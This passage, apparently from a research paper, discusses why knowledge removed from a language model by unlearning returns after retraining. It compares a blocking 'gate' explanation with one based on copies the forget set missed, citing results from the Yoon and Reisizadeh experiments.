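Later experiments found similar recovery, but not all of them used that control. Yoon and colleagues did, by fine-tuning on other authors. In the news experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues, the model scored 22.5 for reproducing articles after unlearning with gradient difference and 73.2 after retraining, well above the original model's 56.3. The retraining texts came from the same set as the test, so some of that rise must be new learning.

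The retraining data never mentions the tested facts, so it can affect them only through something they share with the retrained facts. A gate that blocks all the unlearned facts explains their recovery more simply than untrained routes do. Untrained routes could also explain it if retraining connects the test question to a copy that the forget set missed. For instance, unlearning on scientific papers might leave intact a copy that the model uses in conversation, and practice on a few test questions might teach the model to use such copies again. But a gate also explains why the names in Yoon and colleagues' experiment came back on the same kind of question that the forget set contained, where no untrained route was involved.

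The two explanations predict different effects from a broader forget set. If recovery depends on copies that unlearning missed, unlearning in many formats and languages should leave little to recover. If it depends on reopening a gate, a broader set should help only when it makes training reach the fact behind the gate. Yoon and colleagues' reworded questions stopped the names from returning, which is consistent with missed copies. But the rewording also shifted forget training from the stock phrase to the names, so it may have worked by damaging the names themselves.
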